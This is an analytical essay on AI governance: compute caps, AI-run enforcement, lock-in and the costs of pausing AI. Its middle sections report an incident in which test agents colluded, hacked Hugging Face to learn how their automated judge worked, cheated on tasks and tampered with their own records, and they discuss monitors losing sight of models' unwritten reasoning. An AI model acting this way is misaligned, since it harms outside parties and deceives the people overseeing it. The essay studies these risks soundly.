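An American law gives clearer evidence of companies avoiding lawful activity. In March 2018, Congress made websites liable for promoting prostitution. Within days, Craigslist closed its personal ads in the United States, including those of people just looking for a date. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed the law three years later, prosecutors had used its new criminal provision once.

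American courts have blocked some deepfake laws. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election material. The judge ruled that one violated the First Amendment and that the other conflicted with a federal law protecting platforms from liability for what users post. Laws on intimate images have a better record, because they protect privacy and cover much less political speech. The supreme courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent.

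Badly written bans on sexual deepfakes may still fail. In July 2026, xAI sued to block Minnesota's new nudification law. Techdirt strongly condemns nudification apps but called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and thought xAI's constitutional argument was good. According to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, some senators had similar concerns in June about a federal bill on removing deepfakes but expected to resolve them.

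Penalties for dangerous scientific information would create a harder conflict, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask a model the same question about a virus. If developers had to pay whenever an answer contributed to harm, they would have a strong reason to refuse both. Requiring proof of intent would protect the researcher but, as with 842(p), would leave careless developers unpunished.

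### Compared with a compute cap

Content penalties leave most computing alone. A compute cap restricts everyone who needs a large model, including people who would never misuse it.

But a cap would do almost nothing about the harms that content penalties now address. Stable Diffusion, an early image model that anyone could download, took about 150,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. Even if the chips ran at full speed, that is less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP, under a fifth of the level at which MIRI's treaty would ban training. A future cap also could not recall models that people have already downloaded. Mantzarlis found at least two nudification sites that sent users' photos to a model labelled Qwen, the name of the Chinese company Alibaba's downloadable model family.

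A compute cap affects speech less directly than penalties for harmful content do, because it limits the size of a model regardless of what the model writes or draws. MIRI's proposed research ban would restrict speech more directly than a cap, because it would limit what scientists could publish.

The timing of penalties matters most for the worst risks. A law like 842(p) can stop someone who is spreading weapon instructions before an attack happens, but it can't retrieve the copies already shared, and one reader may be enough to carry out the attack. If an AI system escapes human control, there may be no criminal user and no forbidden text or image. A court could then punish only the developer, and only if smaller failures came before the catastrophe.

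## Should advanced AI systems do the enforcing?

Human inspectors, prosecutors and judges may be too slow to enforce rules on AI. On 11 July 2026, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face went from reading files on its servers to running their own code there in less than twelve hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). California sued OpenAI four months later. Some researchers think only other AI systems could respond in time. Their proposals range from software that evaluates data in a sealed room to a single system that would police the whole world.

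### Flagging, judging and acting

An AI system used for enforcement can flag a possible violation for a person to examine, judge whether somebody broke a rule, or impose the consequence itself, such as by blocking an answer, halting a computing cluster or issuing a fine. Mistakes matter more as the system's role grows, because people have fewer chances to catch them.

AI companies already use AI to flag possible misuse. They run classifiers, which are models that screen users' requests to another model and its answers. Anthropic has classifiers that look for attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways past them. The company also set out to build an automated system that could find ways past them at least as well as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October 2026.

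Many classifiers also block what they flag. The Hugging Face attack showed that both too little blocking and too much can cause problems. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its hacking classifiers for the test in which the attack began, and Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. When the investigators later used an OpenAI model to study the attack, the classifiers hindered their work until OpenAI gave them access without the screening.

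Kolt (2026) reports in *Superintelligence and Law* that some American federal judges use AI to research cases and draft opinions, but the decisions are still legally theirs. Kolt expects that governments could eventually let AI agents watch camera footage and issue traffic fines, or even decide which laws to enforce and against whom.

When violations are rare, most flags are wrong even if the classifier is very accurate. Suppose an AI service handles a billion conversations a day and one in a million is dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would find 990 of the 1,000 real cases, along with about a million harmless ones. Only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. Blocking an answer after each flag would inconvenience about a million innocent people a day, and adding a fine would punish them too. Reviewing every flag for five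 minutes would take more than 10,000 full-time staff.

### From sealed-room inspectors to an AI nanny

The AI inspector that Cankaya suggests for the sealed room is the most limited of the stronger proposals. It would read an owner's secret data and report only a verdict. Under MIRI's proposed research ban, for example, it could read an experiment's code, data and results and decide whether the ban covered the experiment. Governments would still choose how to respond to the verdict.

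The AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketched a far more powerful system in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would protect people from dangerous technology while they worked out how to create superintelligence safely. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a version that would prevent superintelligence permanently.

The AI nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a huge number of robots. Its programmed goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its work and helping to end disease and scarcity. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years, it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

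Goertzel argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that human agencies are becoming less able to keep watch. Goertzel also considers a permanent ban on new technology undesirable, and concludes that the world needs a temporary AI guardian. Goertzel dislikes the idea but sees such a guardian, like government, as unpleasant and necessary. The argument also depends on the guardian being much easier to build than a superintelligence that could be relied on to do good.

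Alexey Turchin, who studies risks to human survival, has proposed a version that doesn't need such a capable system. It would use narrow AI, meaning systems good at particular tasks such as analysing surveillance data or planning military operations. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most likely the United States or China, would first use these systems to gain a decisive advantage over every rival. The service would then run a global AI police force to identify people who might build dangerous AI and stop them before they did.

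Turchin's plan doesn't require controlling a superintelligence, but it relies on one government dominating the world, which many people would regard as a catastrophe in itself. It might also start a war. Turchin thinks the government's advantage might last no more than a year, so the government would have to act quickly, and its rivals would have a reason to attack first.

### What AI could do better than human inspectors

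The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why human inspectors might need AI. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words long. Even if each were 750,000 words, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They used AI agents for most of the analysis, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per record. They judged that a similar investigation would have been impossible in that time without AI.

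Speed matters most when a violation could soon become irreversible. If a government seized a million H100s for a forbidden training run, officials elsewhere might have only hours to confirm the alarm, consult their allies and agree on a response. An AI enforcer with access to the hardware could halt the run within seconds. AI enforcers might also be needed when the offender is an AI agent. Kolt points out that nobody knows whether the threat of punishment would deter such agents, because their motivations may differ greatly from those of people and companies. If the threat doesn't deter them, enforcers would have to rely on stopping them.

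AI inspectors could also keep secrets better than people can, because a data centre can erase an AI inspector's memory after each check. The verdicts carry very little information. An inspector that made 10,000 checks a day and reported only a pass or a fail each time would need more than two million years to leak a one-terabyte model through its verdicts, even if someone had secretly designed it to do so. It could leak a short encryption key in under an hour, but only by reporting a suspicious number of false failures.

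### Would the enforcer itself be the danger?

Goertzel calls the nanny "mildly superhuman" but suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. By most definitions, that would make it a superintelligence. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then associated with MIRI's predecessor, objected that making a nanny safe would mean solving most or all of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the nanny can't give people more time to solve those problems, because people would have to solve them before switching it on.

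Goertzel replies that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it repeatedly redesigns itself to become more intelligent, which the nanny wouldn't do. This is a real difference, but the nanny would still need the right goals from the start, because nobody could overrule a system that controlled the world's robots. Goertzel concedes that people can't specify those goals precisely. The nanny would be told to consider that it might be misinterpreting them, but it could misinterpret that instruction too. Goertzel therefore recommends gaining experience with the nanny before giving it much power, and argues that it only has to be better than the alternatives.

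Goertzel's argument has weakened since 2011 because of how AI developed. Goertzel expected advanced AI to have goals that its programmers had written explicitly, and accepted that turning an AI into a nanny might be much harder if its designers had little understanding of how it worked. Today's leading models are closer to the second case, because developers train them on data and rewards and can't simply read off or edit what the models will pursue.

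The objection also applies less to AI enforcers with modest tasks. An AI that checks data-centre records only has to catch people who are using AI tools to try to build a superintelligence, not defeat a superintelligence itself. If a compute cap kept those tools at roughly today's level, enforcers at today's level might be enough. The reliability of current models therefore matters for any plan that relies on AI inspectors.

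### What the Hugging Face attack revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks but took part anyway. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

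The agents mainly aimed to fool an automated judge. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they believed the judge would read their records to check how they had got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the judge worked. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had already obtained by cheating.

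An AI inspector would depend on records like the ones these agents tried to falsify. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in 96 records, about 7% of the total. All the alterations were small tests that were easy to notice, and the agents' stated reasons for tampering concerned the automated scorer, not human readers. But the investigators couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries.

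The AI agents that helped with the investigation made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description, and the AI analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

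These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no evidence that the analysts had lied to them, but said they might not have been able to tell if they had. An AI inspector examining a copy of itself, or a closely related model, would raise the same concern.

The attack doesn't show how often an AI system built for enforcement would fail. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the impossible tasks gave them an unusually strong reason to cheat. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information from the published report.

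But the problem extends beyond one model or company. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

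### Can training make an enforcer reliable?

Developers could train an enforcer specifically to be honest and follow its rules, but good behaviour learned in one setting may not carry over to another. Alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings. Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

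This matters especially for an enforcer because its most important decisions would come in situations that nobody can fully rehearse. Developers can simulate an attempt to build a forbidden superintelligence, but they can't test the enforcer against a real attempt.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training models on situations similar to a test reduced bad behaviour on that test, but not in separate audits. The researchers warned that such training could hide a problem without fixing it. Other methods worked better, including training models to explain why some actions are better than others. Models trained on documents about Anthropic's principles, or on stories about AI systems behaving well, also improved in situations very different from their training. Reliable AI enforcers may therefore be achievable, but these methods reduce bad behaviour without ruling it out.

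People also need to know when an enforcer is going wrong. For now, they can often tell by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports growing concern that this will become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at thinking this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers are developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, which could make up for some of the loss.

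### What would be lost if enforcement were perfect?

Even a completely reliable enforcer could do harm by enforcing every rule to the letter. Police and regulators have limited time, so they miss many violations and ignore others. AI could make it possible to detect and punish even the smallest violations. Kolt calls this "perfect enforcement" and expects it would probably worsen people's relationship with the law.

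Replacing human inspectors with AI systems would mean losing the inspectors' discretion. A human inspector who found a university laboratory with 17 H100s, one more than MIRI's treaty allows, could tell it to unplug one. An AI enforcer could do the same only if its designers had anticipated the case or trusted it to make exceptions. Giving it more freedom to make exceptions would make enforcement depend more on its own judgement.

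People would also find it harder to resist an unjust law. Kolt worries that AI enforcement could crush civil disobedience and punish people before they can challenge a law in court. Under a ban on AI research, for instance, a scientist might publish a forbidden result to show that the ban was blocking harmless medical work. A perfect enforcer would stop the publication, and lawmakers might never see the evidence.

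*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, a July 2026 essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, argues that societies need room to break rules in order to change them. Its examples are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, which were once illegal and widely considered immoral. People experimented with them despite the law, others gradually came to see them as acceptable, and legal change followed. The essay suggests that if AI surveillance had caught every offender immediately, there might have been no counterculture to change anyone's mind.

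The fear of being watched could have a similar effect without any punishment. The essay describes Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and couldn't repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, a surveillance system recognised his face and displayed it on a large electronic billboard with his name, identity number and a message that he was untrustworthy. People who expect such treatment may avoid lawful protest or unpopular opinions as well as crime.

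The arguments against near-perfect enforcement are much stronger for some rules than for others. A society can learn from people who break a drug law because the harm is limited and the law can change later, but it might not get the chance to learn from someone who secretly built a superintelligence. Near-perfect enforcement is therefore easier to defend for a rule that covers only very large training runs than for one that also covers small clusters, published research and private conversations. The rule might have to expand to cover these as training methods improve. The same surveillance system could also enforce unrelated laws.

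Because better training methods weaken a fixed cap, governments might want an AI system to lower the limit continuously. Kolt argues, however, that rules that adapt in real time lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and amount to arbitrary power. A developer could start a legal training run on Monday and be breaking the law by Thursday. Announcing each reduction months in advance would prevent this, but the cap would then respond more slowly to a sudden discovery.

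### How an institution could last for millions of years

Governments have often tried to make their rule permanent, and all have failed so far. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could remove the usual causes of failure. The paper assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and defines it as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

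A written constitution can't answer every question its drafters failed to foresee. An institution with AGI could preserve its goals by storing a whole artificial mind that understood its founders' intentions and could apply them to new cases. It could also keep several digital copies and correct errors by comparing them and taking the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 times, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. With enough copies in different places, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate act could destroy the record.

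AI systems might be built to pursue an institution's goals more single-mindedly than human officials, who have ambitions and loyalties of their own. Developers could also test these systems in many simulated situations. Nobody can yet build such systems reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues suspect that people could learn to, given enough time and effort. They add that misaligned AI will probably take over if people fail to learn this and keep building more powerful AI anyway.

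**Preventing goal drift.** An AI system has to keep learning, and what it learns might gradually change its goals. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to know. The institution could also brief several copies differently and compare their answers. A very cautious institution could forbid any line of thought that might change its values, or halt technological progress.

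An institution with unchallenged military and economic power could keep backups around the world to survive natural disasters, and use loyal AI systems to watch everyone who might threaten it. It wouldn't depend on soldiers who might refuse an order or officials who might join a coup, and its AI systems wouldn't die of old age. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for at least millions of years. The main threats would be alien civilisations and, eventually, running out of usable resources.

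Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible. They don't claim that anyone will build one, and perhaps almost nobody would want one whose goals they couldn't later change. They also don't claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI exists. They consider the first and last steps of their argument solid but are less sure of the middle two, because they can't show that they have identified every possible source of drift. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's findings also cast the most doubt on those two steps, at least for current AI.

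They also don't think all lasting institutions would be bad. Some stability might be necessary to protect basic rights or to stop anyone from locking in terrible values. They find it plausible that a good institution would resist all changes except those made through approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

The argument is relevant to a compute cap because governments that built an AI enforcer to get through a dangerous decade could end up with most of what a permanent regime would need. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could become more stable gradually. Once a society had set up central enforcement of international agreements and constant checks on its essential AI systems, making the arrangement last far longer might take few additional resources.

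### Which safeguards would help?

The most obvious safeguard is to let AI flag violations but have people decide on penalties. This works only if those people have the time and ability to check the AI's findings. In the Hugging Face investigation, AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages in six days, and even the expert investigators had to defer to the AI on many points. An official with hundreds of cases a day would probably approve nearly all of them.

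Governments could let an AI enforcer pause training runs but leave fines, prosecutions and the destruction of hardware to human decision-makers. A pause does little lasting harm if the data centre first saves the unfinished model. The enforcer could pause a run for, say, 48 hours, after which it would resume unless officials extended the pause. Shutting down a whole data centre could be dangerous, even briefly, if it also serves hospitals, so the enforcer would need to be able to stop only the training.

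Using several AI systems would reduce mistakes, provided they don't all make the same ones. In the table, which uses the earlier example of a billion conversations a day, a second, equally accurate classifier must also flag a conversation before anyone acts.

| Second classifier | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 0.1% |
| Repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 500,000 | 0.2% |
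| Makes its mistakes independently | 1,000 | About 50% |

Real systems may be closer to the middle row. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture", because companies and governments are likely to build their AI agents on the same few models, which would give the agents similar biases and blind spots. For an international cap, China and the United States could each supply an inspector based on a separately developed model. That would be better than two copies of one model, but Chinese developers have trained some models on the answers of American ones, so even these inspectors might share some weaknesses.

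The right to appeal is harder to combine with secrecy. An inspector that can report only "violation" protects the owner's data but gives the owner no explanation to dispute. A small panel of people from both sides and a neutral country could hear the appeal inside the sealed room and examine the disputed evidence there. The panel would learn some secrets, so governments would want to keep hearings rare, which requires a low rate of false alarms.

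Expiry dates would give people a regular opportunity to change or abolish the enforcer. Goertzel's 200 years is far too long, since nobody who approved the nanny would live to see the handover. The handover would also depend on the nanny obeying its original instructions. A safer design would run the enforcer on chips with expiring licences, so that it stopped working unless several governments renewed them every year or two. The enforcer must have no way to renew its own licence, which may be hard to ensure, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. The governments would also need to keep enough trained human inspectors to take over if they failed to agree on a renewal and the cap suddenly lost its enforcer.

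## What would caps and monitoring cost?

Inspectors and equipment would probably be among the smaller costs of a compute cap. The larger costs would fall on companies that sell chips and AI models, and on everyone who would have benefited from AI that the cap prevented. Few of these costs have published estimates.

### Inspectors and equipment

Nobody appears to have published a budget for enforcing a worldwide cap, but the IAEA's spending is a rough guide. The agency spends about €150 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear safeguards, or about €540,000 per inspector, including laboratories, travel and equipment. At that rate, the 470 inspectors Shavit's scheme would need today would cost about €250 million a year, and the 4,700 needed for MIRI's lower limit would cost about €2.5 billion.

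Cankaya hopes to keep the cost of monitoring equipment below 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, a rate of about $430 billion a year. Equipping a year's sales at that rate would cost $4.3 billion at 1% and $43 billion at 10%. Checking the chips' locations would add only a few million dollars a year, not counting the work of following up alarms.

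MIRI's proposed treaty would also require anyone with more than 16 H100s in one cluster to keep them at a monitored site. Large cloud companies could turn their existing buildings into monitored sites, but many universities and small firms would have to relocate their machines, split them up or sell them. No published estimate covers these costs.

### Lost sales

Chip makers have the most money at stake. Nvidia got about 93% of its revenue from data centres in the October quarter and had net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter.

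Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production quotas without giving a number, so we can only illustrate the possible loss. Nvidia's data-centre sales had more than doubled in a year. A quota that froze them at the previous year's level would have cut that quarter's sales by about $56 billion, if prices had stayed the same. But scarce chips would sell for more, as oil does when producers agree to pump less, so Nvidia might lose much less than $56 billion while its customers paid more for each chip.

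A sudden quota would do the most damage, because Nvidia orders parts and manufacturing long in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The new total is more than three and a half times its quarterly data-centre sales. Nvidia and its suppliers would have to settle who would pay for chips they could no longer make. Governments could reduce the damage by announcing a quota a year or two ahead, but buyers would use the time to stockpile chips.

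Lost sales overstate the cost to society. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so most of what customers pay is profit and overheads rather than the cost of making the chips. Customers who bought fewer chips could spend the money on something else, and the electricity and engineers' time would be available for other uses.

A cap on training alone would cost chip makers less, because companies would still need chips to run existing models. AI developers could keep selling access to those models, but they would lose the income they expected from better ones, and their share prices depend heavily on that income. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but do not estimate how large those costs would be.

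### What countries and researchers would give up

Scher and colleagues also concede that the treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and America's technological lead, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. The lead is valuable, but *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage by Amodei saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A worldwide halt would stop China from overtaking the United States through larger training runs, but would also stop the United States from extending its lead.

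China has so far rejected slowing down. In Leicht and Singer's interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Singer thought this position probably reflected China's rivalry with the United States and could shift once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. China would then weigh the cost of a halt against a danger it had seen itself.

The research ban would directly affect the thousands or tens of thousands of people who can advance general-purpose AI. Many could move to safety research or specialised applications, so job losses might be modest. The loss of discoveries is much harder to judge, because general methods often turn out to be useful in unexpected fields. The damage outside AI could therefore be greater than the negligible amount Scher and colleagues hope for. A ban in 2016, for example, might have delayed the transformer, which Google researchers introduced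 in 2017 to improve machine translation. It might also have delayed AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which adapted the transformer's central idea.

### Guardrails

Sastry and colleagues warn that careless compute governance could invade privacy, expose commercial and strategic secrets, and concentrate power. It could also fail, for example because developers evade it or find better training methods, and would still have done most of this harm. They recommend five guardrails, and MIRI's treaty meets some of them better than others.

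| Guardrail | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|
| Leave out small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing | Leaves out most individuals now, but its limits would have to fall if training methods kept improving |
| Develop and use methods that protect privacy | Would begin with inspectors on site, because the technical methods aren't ready |
| Use compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance | Meets this if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes |
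| Review from time to time which technologies to control | Lets its members change the thresholds |
| Add substantive and procedural safeguards | Suggests shared control, narrow powers and openness, with details left to governments |

The first guardrail limits the burden of caps and monitoring the most, because it exempts nearly everyone who uses a computer. It would also be the hardest guardrail to maintain under a long-lasting cap.

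### Benefits that would come later

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so better medicine could save at most that many a year.

The true number is probably much lower, at least at first. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss the argument that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, hold medicine back, because trials take years due to regulation and safety risks. They accept that trials are a real bottleneck and want researchers to look for faster ways to test drugs, such as computer simulation. If existing AI can suggest more drugs than hospitals can test, faster trials would save more lives than a more capable model, and a compute cap wouldn't prevent faster trials.

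MIRI's treaty would also allow AI built for specific purposes, including medicine. That would preserve some of the benefits, but nobody knows how many. A specialised model may be enough to design a drug for a known target, while understanding a disease like Alzheimer's might take the kind of general reasoning that the treaty would hold back.

### How many lives is a delay worth?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and disease, so that everyone faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. If it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, launching it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400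 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%. A gamble near the 97% limit could also be unwise, because almost every outcome is the death of everyone. The average is high only because people live for so long in the few outcomes where they survive. A surgical patient can also refuse the operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for billions of people who hadn't agreed.

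Bostrom's first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, whereas a pause delays the launch. For a simpler example, suppose 8.3 billion people are alive, 62 million die each year, and a successful superintelligence would immediately end all those deaths, while a failed one would kill everyone. During a five-year pause, 310 million people would die, leaving 96.3% of today's population alive.

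If the risk is 10% now, an immediate launch leaves 90% of people alive on average. If the pause lowers the risk to r, waiting leaves 96.3% × (1 − r) alive, so waiting saves more lives only if the pause brings the risk below 6.5%. The table shows the average number of lives a five-year pause would save or lose if it halved the risk, and if it cut the risk by only a tenth.

| Risk if launched now | Pause halves the risk | Pause cuts the risk by a tenth |
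|---|---|---|
| 1% | 267 million lost | 299 million lost |
| 5% | 95 million lost | 255 million lost |
| 10% | 120 million saved | 199 million lost |
| 25% | 766 million saved | 33 million lost |
| 50% | 1.8 billion saved | 244 million saved |

People who accept every assumption here could therefore still disagree about a pause if they disagree about the risk or about what researchers would achieve in five years. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. At 10%, the pause is worthwhile if it halves the risk and harmful if it cuts the risk by only a tenth, and no one can measure the reduction in advance.

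The longer a pause lasts, the more it has to reduce the risk to save lives on balance. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, about 620 million people would die in the meantime, and the delay would have to cut a 10% risk to below 2.7%. During a 20-year halt, 1.2 billion people would die, or 15% of the population, so the halt couldn't save lives on balance if the risk started at 10%, even if it removed the risk entirely.

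These figures favour an early launch because they are based on the assumption that superintelligence would end all deaths immediately. If it instead prevented only one death in ten, a five-year pause that halved the risk would save lives as long as the starting risk was above about 1%.

The example also ignores future generations. Extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay would only make them wait for better medicine. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future people count as much as present ones, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people alive today, and cautions in a note to its forum version that other important factors would have to be considered before choosing a timeline. MIRI's case for a decades-long halt is much easier to defend if future generations count.

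### When would a pause help most?

In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety improves over time. When the starting risk is low, the best choice in these models is usually to launch as soon as possible. At higher risks it is better to wait, though seldom for more than a few years unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. The best delay is longest at intermediate rates of safety progress, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless.

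The models probably overstate the harm of short delays. They spread deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, so 2.5% of people die each year. The actual rate is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are far from old age.

Bostrom finds that in many of the scenarios the best plan is to move quickly until a system is ready and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers could then learn more from the real system than they could from weaker ones. Scher and colleagues instead want to stop before such a system exists. A cap on training suits their plan but works against Bostrom's, which requires control over how people use a finished model. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

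Delaying advanced AI would hurt some people more than others. People who are old, seriously ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, while those who are young, healthy and well-off can more easily wait for a safer one. Any single launch date for the whole world would be too late for some people and too early for others.

### What Anthropic's delay bought

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that it could grow longer. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier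 model to make its successors more capable.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be substantial for Anthropic's position in the race, but Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project estimated it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay applies to one stage of one company's work, and Anthropic's other research continues.

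The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. It also favours a much stricter pause, so it has some reason to stress how little voluntary restraint achieves. Even if the true figure were five times as high, six weeks of restraint would gain about two weeks.

Lifland expects waiting periods to do more, if companies keep them up while AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period before a new model can improve its successors | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
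|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal for a law) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Anthropic's delay doesn't seem to have cost its investors much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the delay may have disrupted little because Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and planned to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out.

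The days gained are also only part of the benefit. Suppose the delay postponed superintelligence by two or three days, and each day led to 170,000 deaths, for a total of 340,000 to 510,000. Improving security and alignment would offset those deaths if it lowered the risk of human extinction by about 1 in 20,000. Six weeks of careful work at a leading company might plausibly achieve that, even though it barely slows the industry.

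Lifland thinks reducing the risk as far as Amodei wants would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. No company or country could provide that much time by itself. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

### Would it be cheaper to prepare for the damage?

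Governments could accept that powerful AI will spread, and put more money into limiting the harm. Kapoor and colleagues call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. It could mean securing software before attackers find its weaknesses, keeping hospitals running when their computers fail, or stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing AI can gain valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

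Their view follows from *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, which would give society time to adapt. They also doubt that AI is close to automating its own development. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests otherwise, though much of it came from tasks with clear right answers, on which Kapoor and colleagues agree AI has improved quickly.

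Resilience also costs money. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. That equals about three weeks of Nvidia's data-centre sales, but it is what one funder chose to spend, and nobody has worked out how much would be enough. The need is also growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American power, water and other critical systems are adopting AI faster than their operators can guard against the risks.

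Spending on resilience would do some good even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than people fear, since hackers and natural pandemics exist anyway. Unlike a cap, it would also protect against models that people have already downloaded. It also doesn't require an agreement with China.

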